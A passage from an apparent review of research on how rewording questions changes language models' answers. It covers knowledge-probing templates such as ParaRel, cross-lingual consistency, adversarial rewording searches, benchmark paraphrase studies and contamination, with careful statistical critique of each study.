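The excess is zero if the rewording doesn't change the chance of a right answer. If the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.6, runs under different wordings disagree 42 percent of the time, and repeated runs of the same wording disagree 33 percent of the time on average, so the excess is 9 points. Most of the flips in this example would have happened without the rewording, even though it lowered the chance of a right answer by 30 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues made a similar subtraction for models used as judges.

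Two runs per wording are enough to estimate the average excess over a large test, but not to identify which items the wording affected. Even with 20 runs per wording, the measured difference for an item with a probability near 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 16 points from chance alone. Researchers who select the items with the largest changes should test them again with new runs, because some will have been selected by chance.

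If answers change more often when a prompt is reworded than when it is repeated, the change in the prompt mattered. To show that the wording mattered, researchers should also find that rewording has a larger effect than adding irrelevant text or making another change that leaves the question the same. The evidence is stronger if they can predict the new answer from the words they chose, as Gan and Ng tried to do by using words found near a wrong answer.

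Even when chance explains a flip, the model's uncertainty may have a cause, such as the instruction in Errica and colleagues' test that did not specify where dates belonged. Repeated runs can show that a model is unsure, but someone has to read the question to find out whether it justifies that uncertainty.

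## Factual answers under different wordings

BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel, but "DirectX is created by ___" with Microsoft, the correct answer. Whether this counts as knowledge of who makes DirectX depends on the standard. A researcher could require the correct answer under one chosen wording, at least one of several, or all of them. The number of facts credited to a model differs widely between these standards, and researchers disagree about which comes closest to measuring knowledge.

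### Filling in blanks

BERT learned by guessing hidden words in text, so researchers could hide the answer in a sentence to test whether BERT had stored that fact. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a fact as known if the model correctly filled a blank such as "Dante was born in ___". For their largest test, they took about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote one sentence template for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth. The models ranked about 21,000 words for every blank.

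BERT-large put the right word first for 32.3 percent of the facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent. But the right word was among BERT's top ten predictions about 60 percent of the time, and some misses were very close. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability. Rome ranked first, so BERT was scored as not knowing the right answer, Florence.

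Petroni and colleagues argued that a single template gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might work where the first failed. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and finds nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for". The comparison is only partly apt because BERT always returns something, so rewording the prompt can make it name a different employer, which would be a fault in a database.

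Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise the lower bound by finding better templates. They collected phrases that link the two names in Wikipedia sentences and reworded existing templates by translating them into German and back. Choosing the best template for each relation, based on a separate set of facts, raised accuracy from 31.1 to 34.1 percent for BERT-base and from 32.3 to 39.4 percent for BERT-large. Combining several templates raised BERT-base to 39.6 percent.

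The model could therefore give some correct answers that the first templates missed. But a template can also score better without drawing on any knowledge of the person or thing named in the prompt. In the test data, French is the answer to more than half of the questions about native languages, so a template that merely made "French" more likely would score higher. Jiang and colleagues therefore also reported an average that gives every distinct answer equal weight. On that measure, always giving the most common answer scores 2.2 percent instead of 22.0.

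### ParaRel

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested how the choice of template affects a model's answers. They built ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 relations. They started with templates from Petroni and colleagues and added correct rewordings from Jiang and colleagues. They found more by searching Wikipedia for sentences that state the facts, and wrote others themselves. Two more experts corrected the templates and discarded any they could not agree on.

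Graduate students then compared 156 new patterns with the originals, with names filled in, and accepted 95.5 percent as rewordings. This figure is somewhat high because the researchers asked the students to look again at any pair where their answer differed from the expected one. The pairs also only had to mean approximately the same thing, a standard taken from Bhagat and Hovy. In a sample of 100 accepted pairs, ten differed in tense, such as "is developed by" and "was developed by", which can have different answers if another company has taken over the product.

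To measure consistency, Elazar and colleagues used relations where each subject has only one right answer, and limited the model's choice to the answers that occur in the data for that relation. They then compared every pair of patterns. If a relation has n patterns and g_a of them lead to answer a for a given subject, the share of pairs that agree is

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{\sum_a g_a(g_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

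The table applies this to some of BERT-large's answers, using three patterns for each fact.

| Fact | Answers under the three patterns | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 |
| Nissan makes the Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| Yahoo developed Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
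| The capital of Wales is Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |

The patterns for Pauw, a Dutch statesman, were "X was born in Y", "X is native to Y" and "X is a Y-born person". In encyclopedias, "native to" usually introduces the home of a plant or animal, and the name before "-born" is often a country. Madagascar and Luxembourg suit those phrases, so BERT's answers may have been based on the phrasing more than on Pauw. This would fit the view that models' answers depend on wording rather than meaning, but one example can't establish it.

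With more patterns, a few differing answers lower the score a lot. If six of eight patterns gave Amsterdam and the other two gave Paris, 16 of the 28 pairs would agree, or 57 percent. The models' average scores were close to this.

| Model | Accuracy with the original pattern | Agreement between pairs | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
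| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% | 63.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| Most common answer every time | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

BERT-large thus got 30, 48 or 66 percent of the facts right, depending on the standard. Its answers agreed for 92 percent of pairs about which country a city is the capital of, but for only 44 percent of pairs about who owns something. Even when the patterns shared their main words and grammatical structure, and differed only in things like tense or word order, the answers agreed for only 78.7 percent of pairs.

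Relations with higher consistency tended to have higher accuracy, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model. Consistency can therefore help predict which kinds of answer to trust, even without an answer key. It is only a rough guide for single facts, because BERT-large's answers still agreed for 48.1 percent of pairs when no pattern produced the right answer, compared with 65.2 percent when at least one did.

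### Training a model to agree with itself

Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT-base more consistent. For each fact, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers under each pattern. If Q_n is this set of probabilities under pattern n, the training penalty is

$$L_c = \sum_{n<m} \left[ D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \right]$$

D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The researchers added this penalty, with an adjustable weight, to BERT's usual training task of filling in hidden words. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others.

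Agreement between pairs rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent and strict accuracy from 27.3 to 33.2 percent. Training on the patterns without the penalty raised agreement to 60.9 percent, so nearly half of the gain in agreement came from the extra practice. When the researchers kept the penalty but dropped the usual training task, agreement reached 80.8 percent, but accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 percent. The full method brought no improvement on Gan and Ng's reworded questions, which are about a passage.

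### Larger models and models that look things up

The models in ParaRel's first test were small by later standards. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, tested four sizes of LLaMA, a family of Meta models from 2023. They first cleaned the data because some questions had two right answers, which could be counted as a contradiction. For example, the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as makers of the SNES-CD. The smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), gave the same answer to both wordings in 67 percent of pairs, and the largest, with 65 billion, did so in 71 percent. Accuracy rose more, from 67 to 75 percent.

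Retrieving documents improved agreement more than increasing model size did. Atlas, a model with only 330 million parameters that retrieves Wikipedia passages before answering, reached 74 percent agreement. Without the passages, it fell to 60 percent, about the same as BERT-large. Atlas and LLaMA were also trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

Hagström and colleagues then gave Atlas the same relevant passages for every wording of a fact. Agreement rose, but only to 79 percent of pairs. Identical but irrelevant passages lowered it to about 60 percent, so the relevant passages helped because of their content, not just because they stayed the same.

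Some of the disagreement came from the test. The possible birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland, and a model that gave one and then the other was counted as inconsistent. Some patterns were also awkward English that people would understand but seldom write, such as saying that the painter Anne Redpath "died at Edinburgh". All the models were less consistent when the wording was unnatural.

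### The same fact in another language

Translating a question is an extreme case of rewording, since the words all change but the fact requested stays the same. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages by machine, with human review for 11. Two multilingual models were about as consistent in English as the English BERT, but considerably less consistent in other languages. Poor translations may explain part of the gap.

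That test compared wordings within each language. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) instead compared one language with another, using a measure called RankC. The model ranks the same M candidate answers in both languages. For each depth j, the researcher finds the share of the first j candidates that the two rankings have in common, P@j, and takes a weighted average that gives most weight to the top:

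$$\text{RankC} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, P@j \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{M-k}}$$

With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model swaps the first and second candidates between the two languages, RankC is 0.33. If it swaps the second and third, RankC is 0.88. The score doesn't depend on whether the first answer is right, so a model can score well by making the same mistake in both languages.

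Agreement between languages was low, and it was no higher in larger models. It was higher for languages that share more vocabulary, which suggested to the researchers that facts pass between languages through shared words more than through a common store of meanings. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that answers rarely agreed when the model failed to connect the name of a person or place in one language with its name in the other. Adding the English name to the question improved accuracy and agreement.

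Newer models still have this problem. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested Gemma 3, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025, and found that their factual answers differed systematically between languages. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each fact and compared how often each answer appeared, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

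### Searching for the wording that fails

Fill-in-the-blank tests suit few current models because people now ask models whole questions. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) was an early test with whole questions, comparing the meaning of free-text answers to reworded TruthfulQA questions. But rewording a whole question can easily change its meaning by accident. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that reworded a question about someone's nationality as one about their ethnic background. When the rewriting model did not see the right answer, exact-match accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 37.0 to 27.4 percent. The researchers attributed much of this drop to such changes of meaning.

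In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu and colleagues trained a model to reword questions in ways that cause wrong answers but keep the meaning. It wrote several rewordings of each question, and a judge model gave a score of zero to any that changed the question's meaning. In the first stage of training, the other rewordings earned points for keeping the meaning and for differing from one another. In the second stage, a rewording earned points only if it also made a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly before.

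The table shows how often a single one of these rewordings turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often at least one of five did. SimpleQuestions and PopQA are sets of short factual questions. The rates for GPT-5 are slightly higher than those given earlier, which were measured using a smaller version of the rewriting model.

| Model | SimpleQuestions: one | Any of five | PopQA: one | Any of five | TruthfulQA: one | Any of five |
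|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 36.5% | 80.9% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 38.1% | 81.9% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 49.8% | 65.4% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 8.3% | 17.6% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 was much steadier than the other models, but on SimpleQuestions it still got 26.0 percent of the questions wrong at least once in five rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 9.9 percent chance of causing an error, that figure would be about 41 percent, so the errors were concentrated in particular questions. GPT-5 may not have learned those facts reliably, or the questions may be unclear.

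Yu and colleagues count only answers that change from right to wrong, so a lucky first guess followed by a wrong one also counts as a failure caused by the rewording. This matters most for weak models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 25 percent of SimpleQuestions correctly before the rewording.

Training the rewriting model made its rewordings harder to answer correctly, but part of the rise in failures came from the model keeping the meaning more often. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 34.0 percent of single rewordings from the untrained model and 55.1 percent from the trained one. Only rewordings that kept the meaning could count as failures, and training raised their share from 64.7 to 87.5 percent. Among rewordings that kept the meaning, the failure rate rose from roughly 53 to 63 percent, assuming that each rewriting model kept the meaning as often on the questions Llama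 had answered correctly as it did overall.

*SECA* (2025) searches separately for a rewording of each multiple-choice question that makes a model more likely to pick a chosen wrong option. One model proposes rewordings, and another rejects any that add or leave out information or read unnaturally. The method keeps the version that most increases the wrong option's probability, then repeats the process from that version. The search caused many more errors in most subjects, but it had less effect in subjects that mainly test recall, such as law, than in those that test reasoning. Rewording may therefore change a model's answers less when a question asks for stored facts.

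Like the earlier searches, these methods show that a bad wording exists, but they don't measure how often people would use it. Suppose 1 in 200 natural wordings of a question leads to an error. A person who asks once has a 0.5 percent chance of getting a wrong answer, but a search through 1,000 such wordings would almost certainly find one that fails. The search result is more useful to someone who expects hostile users. To estimate the risk for ordinary users, a researcher would need to sample the wordings they use and weight each by how common it is.

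### Whether a model that wavers knows the fact

By Petroni and Jiang's reasoning, one correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact, and wrong answers under other wordings are failures to retrieve it. The DirectX example supports this. Under the wording that made BERT answer Intel, its second choice out of thousands of words was Microsoft, which would be very unlikely if BERT had stored nothing about the connection between DirectX and Microsoft.

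Alternatively, a model with several tries will sometimes be right by luck. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right city from a short list, it will do so at least once in nine independent tries about 61 percent of the time. ParaRel has almost nine patterns per relation, so many of the 65.7 percent of facts that BERT-large got right under at least one wording may have been lucky guesses. This calculation overstates the role of luck, because BERT often repeated the same wrong answer and its tries were therefore not fully independent.

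Guesses can also be better than random. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, cites evidence that BERT could guess answers from surface cues in the prompt. Hagström and colleagues point to questions that contain their own answer, such as which company makes the Nokia N9. They note that the models in their test had to choose an answer and could not express doubt, so a correct answer to one wording does not show whether the model had stored the fact.

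Yu and colleagues provide some newer evidence that a model can know a fact without reliably producing it. They trained Qwen3-8B further on rewordings from their generator, then tested it on up to eight rewordings of each question written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. On SimpleQuestions, strict accuracy rose from 5.7 to 18.3 percent, while any-wording accuracy fell from 42.0 to 36.0 percent. The model probably became more consistent on facts it could already produce under some wordings, and lost some lucky answers. If the training had mainly taught new facts, any-wording accuracy should have risen too. Strict accuracy also rose on PopQA, a set the model had not trained on, from 6.1 to 10.6 percent.

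Which standard to use depends partly on who is asking. A researcher who wants to know what a model has stored can find the best wording by checking answers against a key. Someone who doesn't know where Pauw was born can't tell that "was born in" produced the right answer and "is native to" did not, so strict accuracy over ordinary wordings is more relevant to them.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a model may have learned a fact from text that phrases it differently from the prompt. BERT may have seen a sentence saying that Pauw "was born in Amsterdam" and learned to complete that sentence, without learning anything it could use when the question took another form. Its right answer would then come from training rather than luck, but would still depend on the wording.

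## Benchmark scores on reworded questions

Researchers usually test models on one wording of each benchmark question, and the most popular benchmarks have been public for years. A good score may therefore depend partly on that wording, or on its presence in the model's training data. Several groups have tested this by rewording whole benchmarks. They mostly report that average accuracy falls by a few points and that models rank in roughly the same order, though many individual answers change. It is less clear how much of the fall comes from the models and how much from faulty rewordings.

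### Thirty-four models on six benchmarks

For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Three cover school science (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and SciQ). The others are MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short text continues). Each question appeared in its original wording and in five rewordings by GPT-4o mini, all with the same answer options. Models had to reply with an option's number, and the researchers took the most probable next token as the answer.

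On average, a model changed its answer between wordings on 15 to 30 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers created 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, picking one of the six wordings at random for each question. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original than on the mixed versions, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored lower. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

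These counts show how many models lost accuracy, but not how much they lost. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so flips on single questions mostly cancel out. A model's score would typically vary by only about 0.2 points between mixed versions, so a drop of that size could put it among the 28.

The published averages don't show how large the drop was either. Mean accuracy was 0.54 under both the first and the last of the five rewordings. Under the original wordings, it was about 0.59 if each benchmark counts equally, but 0.55 if each question does. The average drop could therefore be 5 percentage points or less than 1, depending on how the researchers weighted the benchmarks.

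Rewording the questions barely changed the models' rankings. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than 5 percent of pairs swapped. But the models' average scores ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and a shift of a few points can't reorder models that far apart, so the result is weaker evidence that rankings hold among models with similar scores.

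The instructions given to GPT-4o mini, the rewriting model, may have led it to change more than the wording of some questions. One instruction was to complete sentence fragments in a natural way. A HellaSwag item is an unfinished text with four possible continuations, so a completed version might contain an ending, which could point to the right option or a wrong one, or fit none of them. Some questions in OpenbookQA and RACE are also unfinished sentences, and models changed their answers most on these two benchmarks. Another instruction was to avoid negations, which is difficult when a question asks which option is not true.

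Lunardi and colleagues did not check the rewordings by hand. They argue that the rewordings kept their meaning because the number of different answers grew steadily as they added wordings, whether in the original or reverse order. But this number can't fall when wordings are added, and faulty rewordings would also make it grow. Accuracy was equal under the first and last rewordings, which suggests that the two preserved the meaning about equally well, but both could still have changed it.

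### Models that never change their answer

Six of the 34 models each scored 22 percent on ARC-Challenge, 25 on HellaSwag, 23 on MMLU and 27 on OpenbookQA, and were within a point of each other on the other two benchmarks. Six models guessing independently would be unlikely to match this closely. They probably all picked the same option number for every question, so each score would be the share of questions whose right answer has that number.

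A fixed-answer model is perfectly consistent but scores at chance. Lunardi and colleagues were puzzled to find that, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Fixed-answer models probably explain this, since all six are in that size range. Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (a correlation of 0.79).

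The six models also lower the average rate of changed answers. If they never changed an answer, the other 28 gave more than one answer to about 18 to 36 percent of questions on average, compared with 15 to 30 percent for all 34 models.

### Small changes in the average, larger changes underneath

Faghih and colleagues had models write their own answers, so a preference for a particular option could not affect the results. They tested 13 models on samples from two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The table gives the results of GPT-4.1 and a less steady model on each test. The last column gives the share of questions whose verdict under the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings.

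| Test | Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Accuracy of the most common verdict | Verdict differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 9.1% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 23.1% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 3.1% |
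| | Llama-3-8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 13.7% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 4.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 22.0% |

Rewording the questions never changed average accuracy by more than 7.3 points. On SimpleQA, when each question was scored by its most common verdict across rewordings, GPT-4.1's accuracy differed from its original accuracy by only 0.1 points. However, it now missed 11.3 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and it correctly answered 7.2 percent of the others. Each group made up about 4 percent of all questions, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

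On the two factual tests, a model could also decline to answer, which the researchers counted separately, so a verdict could change without switching between right and wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 1 percent of SimpleQA correctly, but its verdict differed on 21.8 percent of questions, nearly always because it declined under one wording and gave a wrong answer under another. These changes show inconsistent behaviour, but they don't show that the model knew the answer under one wording and not another.

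### Whether faulty rewordings explain the drop on GSM8K

On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points in each of the 13 models. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 63 percent of the original problems correctly and lost 4.4 points, while GPT-4.1-mini answered 95 percent correctly and lost 5.3. The stronger models should have lost much less if the cause were a poor grasp of language.

Faulty rewordings would affect strong and weak models alike. Suppose that a share f of the rewordings has changed the right answer, and that a model is otherwise perfectly steady. A model with accuracy a then gets the wrong verdict on those it would have answered correctly, so its accuracy falls by

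$$\text{drop} = a \times f$$

For the eight models that scored above 90 percent, f would have to be between about 5 and 7 percent to explain the drops, or slightly higher if one allows for the original wording, which the average includes. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6 percent of 380 GSM8K pairs. If most of those pairs had different answers, faulty rewordings could account for nearly the whole drop in these models.

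Models that reason at length before answering also score lower when questions are reworded. With reasoning switched on, the four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored between 95.2 and 95.9 percent on the original GSM8K problems, but averaged between 90.5 and 91.1 percent over all wordings. Reasoning raised their scores but hardly reduced the drop, which would be expected if the listed answer was wrong for about one rewording in twenty. On MATH-500, two of the reasoning models answered every original problem correctly but averaged only about 97 percent over all wordings.

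Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, keeping a rewording only if both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 judged it equivalent. The share of questions whose verdict changed fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1. It hardly changed for Llama-3-8B (13.7 to 13.1 percent) and rose for the smallest Qwen3 model (17.7 to 18.8 percent). Faulty rewordings therefore seem to explain a good part of the changed verdicts in strong models but very few in weak ones.

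The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter. This is true of the large number of flips in weaker models, but they don't report how far average accuracy fell under the stricter filter, which would test the drop directly. Another test would be whether different models fail on the same rewordings. If GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B all miss the same one, the rewording is the first thing to suspect.

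Scoring could also have affected the results. For the factual tests, four model judges assessed each answer, and a verdict counted only if at least three agreed. For mathematics, the researchers describe only a step that treats forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal, but do not explain how they found the final number in each reply. Some rewordings asked the question in a casual or supportive tone, and replies in a similar tone might be harder to read automatically.

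The paper also gives conflicting figures for GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K, with 70.0 percent in one table and 87.2 percent in another. The lower figure is consistent with the other rates in its table, but the paper does not explain the difference.

### Losses and gains over many versions

Thakur and colleagues use a method called BenchDrift to count losses and gains separately. A loss is a problem where the model got the original right and at least one reworded version wrong, and a gain is one where it got the original wrong and at least one reworded version right. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. Averaged over the 24 combinations of model and test, 45.9 percent of problems were losses and 28.8 percent were gains.

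| Model | Test | Accuracy, original wording | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 94.8% | 56.8% | 4.2% |
| | MATH-Hard | 61.8% | 45.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 63.8% | 14.8% |
| | MATH-Hard | 26.0% | 25.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 9.0% | 37.6% |

Thakur and colleagues found much larger losses than Faghih and colleagues did, even for the same model. In both studies, gpt-oss-20b answered about 94 percent of the original GSM8K problems correctly. Its strict accuracy was 38 percent in Thakur's study and either 67 or 87 percent in Faghih's, where the same two tables conflict. Thakur and colleagues used more than twice as many versions per problem on average, which by itself lowers strict accuracy.

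They sort their 32 kinds of change, many of which are not rewordings, along four axes:

- Linguistic changes alter wording and style, for example by making a request more polite or retelling a problem as a story.
- Referential changes alter the names of people or things. The method can also convert dates and units, but these benchmarks seldom contain any.
- Pragmatic changes alter the setting, and here they consist of the ten occupational framings.
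- Structural changes alter the layout or the order, or split a problem into smaller questions.

Adding whitespace is the most useful of these edits for comparison because it can't change what a problem asks. It still turned 11.7 percent of right answers wrong, compared with 27.9 percent for retelling a problem as a story. So some of the losses from rewording would have occurred even with an edit that didn't change the meaning.

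The researchers found that strong models lost more problems than they gained, while weak models more often gained. Across the 24 combinations, losses minus gains rose almost linearly with original accuracy (correlation 0.98). They concluded from this that the best models' scores depend most on wording. But a model can lose only problems it first got right and gain only those it first got wrong. If there are enough versions that most answers flip between right and wrong at least once, a model that starts at 95 percent will mainly lose and one that starts at 9 percent will mainly gain, whatever causes the flips.

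Another possible explanation is that some versions are simply easier or harder, which the researchers tested using length as a rough measure of difficulty. Rewording turned 19.6 percent of right answers wrong when the new version was about as long as the original, 28.9 percent when it was shorter, and 34.7 percent when it was more than twice as long. Since both shortening and lengthening did harm, the researchers reject the idea that the problems had just become easier. But faulty versions would produce the same pattern, since a much shorter version may have lost a condition and a much longer one may have gained one.

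The second explanation is that rewording changes only the answers the model gave with low confidence. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's original reply. Rewording turned 38.1 percent of right answers wrong when this average was below 0.85, and still turned 18.5 percent wrong when it was 0.95 or more. This is evidence against the simplest form of the explanation, but a high average can hide an uncertain step. For example, a reply with 99 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.5 averages 0.985 and counts as very confident, even though the token at 0.5 might determine the answer.

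Changing the models that wrote, checked and scored the versions had little effect on the ranking of the tested models, but it changed the size of their losses. When Mistral-Large replaced both the checker and the judge, average losses fell by about a fifth, from 45.9 to 36.2 percent. Changing the writer as well brought them to 34.5 percent. Thakur and colleagues regard these shifts as within the margin of error for a single model and test, but that margin is at most 4.4 points, and an average over 24 combinations should be more precise.

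Some original scores also look wrong. Qwen3-8B got 48.0 percent on GSM8K here and 93.2 percent in Faghih and colleagues' test. That gap is too large to come from different samples of problems. In one printed example, the model correctly adds up the price of four apples and two oranges in a story but fails when the fruit is at a farmers' market. A model that can solve 93 percent of GSM8K should manage both, so the setup may have cut off some of its answers, for example by limiting the length of replies.

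### Questions chosen because a model wavers

*RoParQ* keeps only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent. The researcher gave this model each question in three wordings (the original, a rewording by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and another by Claude 3.5 Sonnet), each with the answer options in eight orders. A wording passed if the model was right under all eight orders, and a question entered the benchmark if one or two of its three wordings passed. One wrong answer out of 24 was enough to include a question, so the order of the options, rather than the wording, could have caused some of the inconsistency.

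This selection kept 24 percent of the general-knowledge questions and 39 percent of the mathematics questions. To compare models, the researcher took the standard deviation σ of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, and defined

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i\right)$$

Each one-point increase in score means the average deviation is half as large. On the general-knowledge questions, the deviation was about 22 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were chosen because Llama-3.1-8B answered them inconsistently, so it was bound to do badly, and the comparison exaggerates the other models' advantage.

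The same selection makes a training experiment harder to interpret, because almost any change to Llama-3.1-8B might have made it look more consistent on questions picked for its earlier lapses. The researcher trained three small models to restate a question before answering it. Llama-3.1-8B became clearly more consistent on both general knowledge and mathematics, though its accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.8 to 68.5 percent. The two models that had played no part in the selection improved less on general knowledge, and one of them became slightly less consistent in mathematics.

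The scores from before the selection are more useful for judging ordinary rewording. Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.7 percent of the original mathematics questions correctly, 58.2 percent of Claude's rewordings and 53.8 percent of Gemini's. On general knowledge questions, it scored 78.5, 79.2 and 77.0 percent respectively. The original questions and the model under test were the same, so the change in score depended on which model did the rewording. Gemini's versions may have been less faithful, or just further from the original wording.

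Other studies have reworded mathematics problems to test whether wording affects how hard they are for a model. Faghih and colleagues cite *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 study by Han, Seo and colleagues as evidence that rewording can change performance substantially. They say both studies measured changes in overall accuracy and so could miss losses and gains that cancel out.

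### Whether a drop shows memorised questions

Researchers call it contamination when a model has seen benchmark questions and their answers in training. Such a model may recognise the original wording and fail on a new one. Navarro Carranza suggests this may be why the two models he tested lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. But he did not check whether the questions were in the training data, and when he read some of the rewordings, he found that a few had added or left out information.

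Lunardi and colleagues checked whether more models did better on the original wording when a benchmark was older, reasoning that older questions are more likely to have leaked. The data showed this pattern, but the correlation was only −0.33, and with six benchmarks it would need a magnitude of about 0.81 to be statistically significant. All six date from 2017 to 2020, before any of the models appeared, so every model could have seen every benchmark. The researchers also found that answers varied similarly on test questions and on questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which developers may use openly. If memorised wording caused most of the variation, one might expect more of it on the training questions.

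Rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation can't explain these cases, and that sensitivity to wording may be mistaken for contamination. Memorisation could still be one cause among several, since a model could have memorised some questions and be sensitive to the wording of others. But it doesn't fit well with the uniform drop on GSM8K. The 13 models come from several developers and differ greatly in size, so they are unlikely to have memorised the test to the same degree.

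A stronger design is to train a model on the test questions deliberately. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on three passes through six whole benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 other examples. Its average score was 53.3 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. Leaked questions can therefore raise scores by more than any of the average drops in Faghih and colleagues' study. But even this model missed nearly half the questions, so training on a question does not guarantee a right answer.

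Rewording may also fail to expose contamination. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), researchers trained models on reworded test questions, and the models then scored similarly to GPT-4 on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. What the models learned from one wording carried over to another, so a model can benefit from leaked questions without losing much when the questions are reworded. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that leaks are therefore hard to remove. Reworded questions, partial solutions and online discussions can remain in the training data after a developer deletes exact copies.

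*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) combines both approaches, comparing original and reworded questions on 47 released models and on 74 versions of Llama-2-7b that were each trained on one benchmark. Some of these versions had seen the original test, some a reworded test, and a control group only the questions meant for training. Comparing these groups shows how a known leak changes the gap between scores on the two wordings, and how large the gap is without a leak.

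The researchers found that contamination raised the released models' scores by similar amounts and rarely changed their ranking, which agrees with the stable rankings in Lunardi and colleagues' study. But reworded questions that are slightly faulty or harder to read would also lower every model's score by a similar amount. The control models help to distinguish this effect from contamination, although they all derive from one small model from 2023, and a newer model might handle awkward wording differently. The ranking result is more reliable because it depends on differences between models that all answered the same reworded questions.

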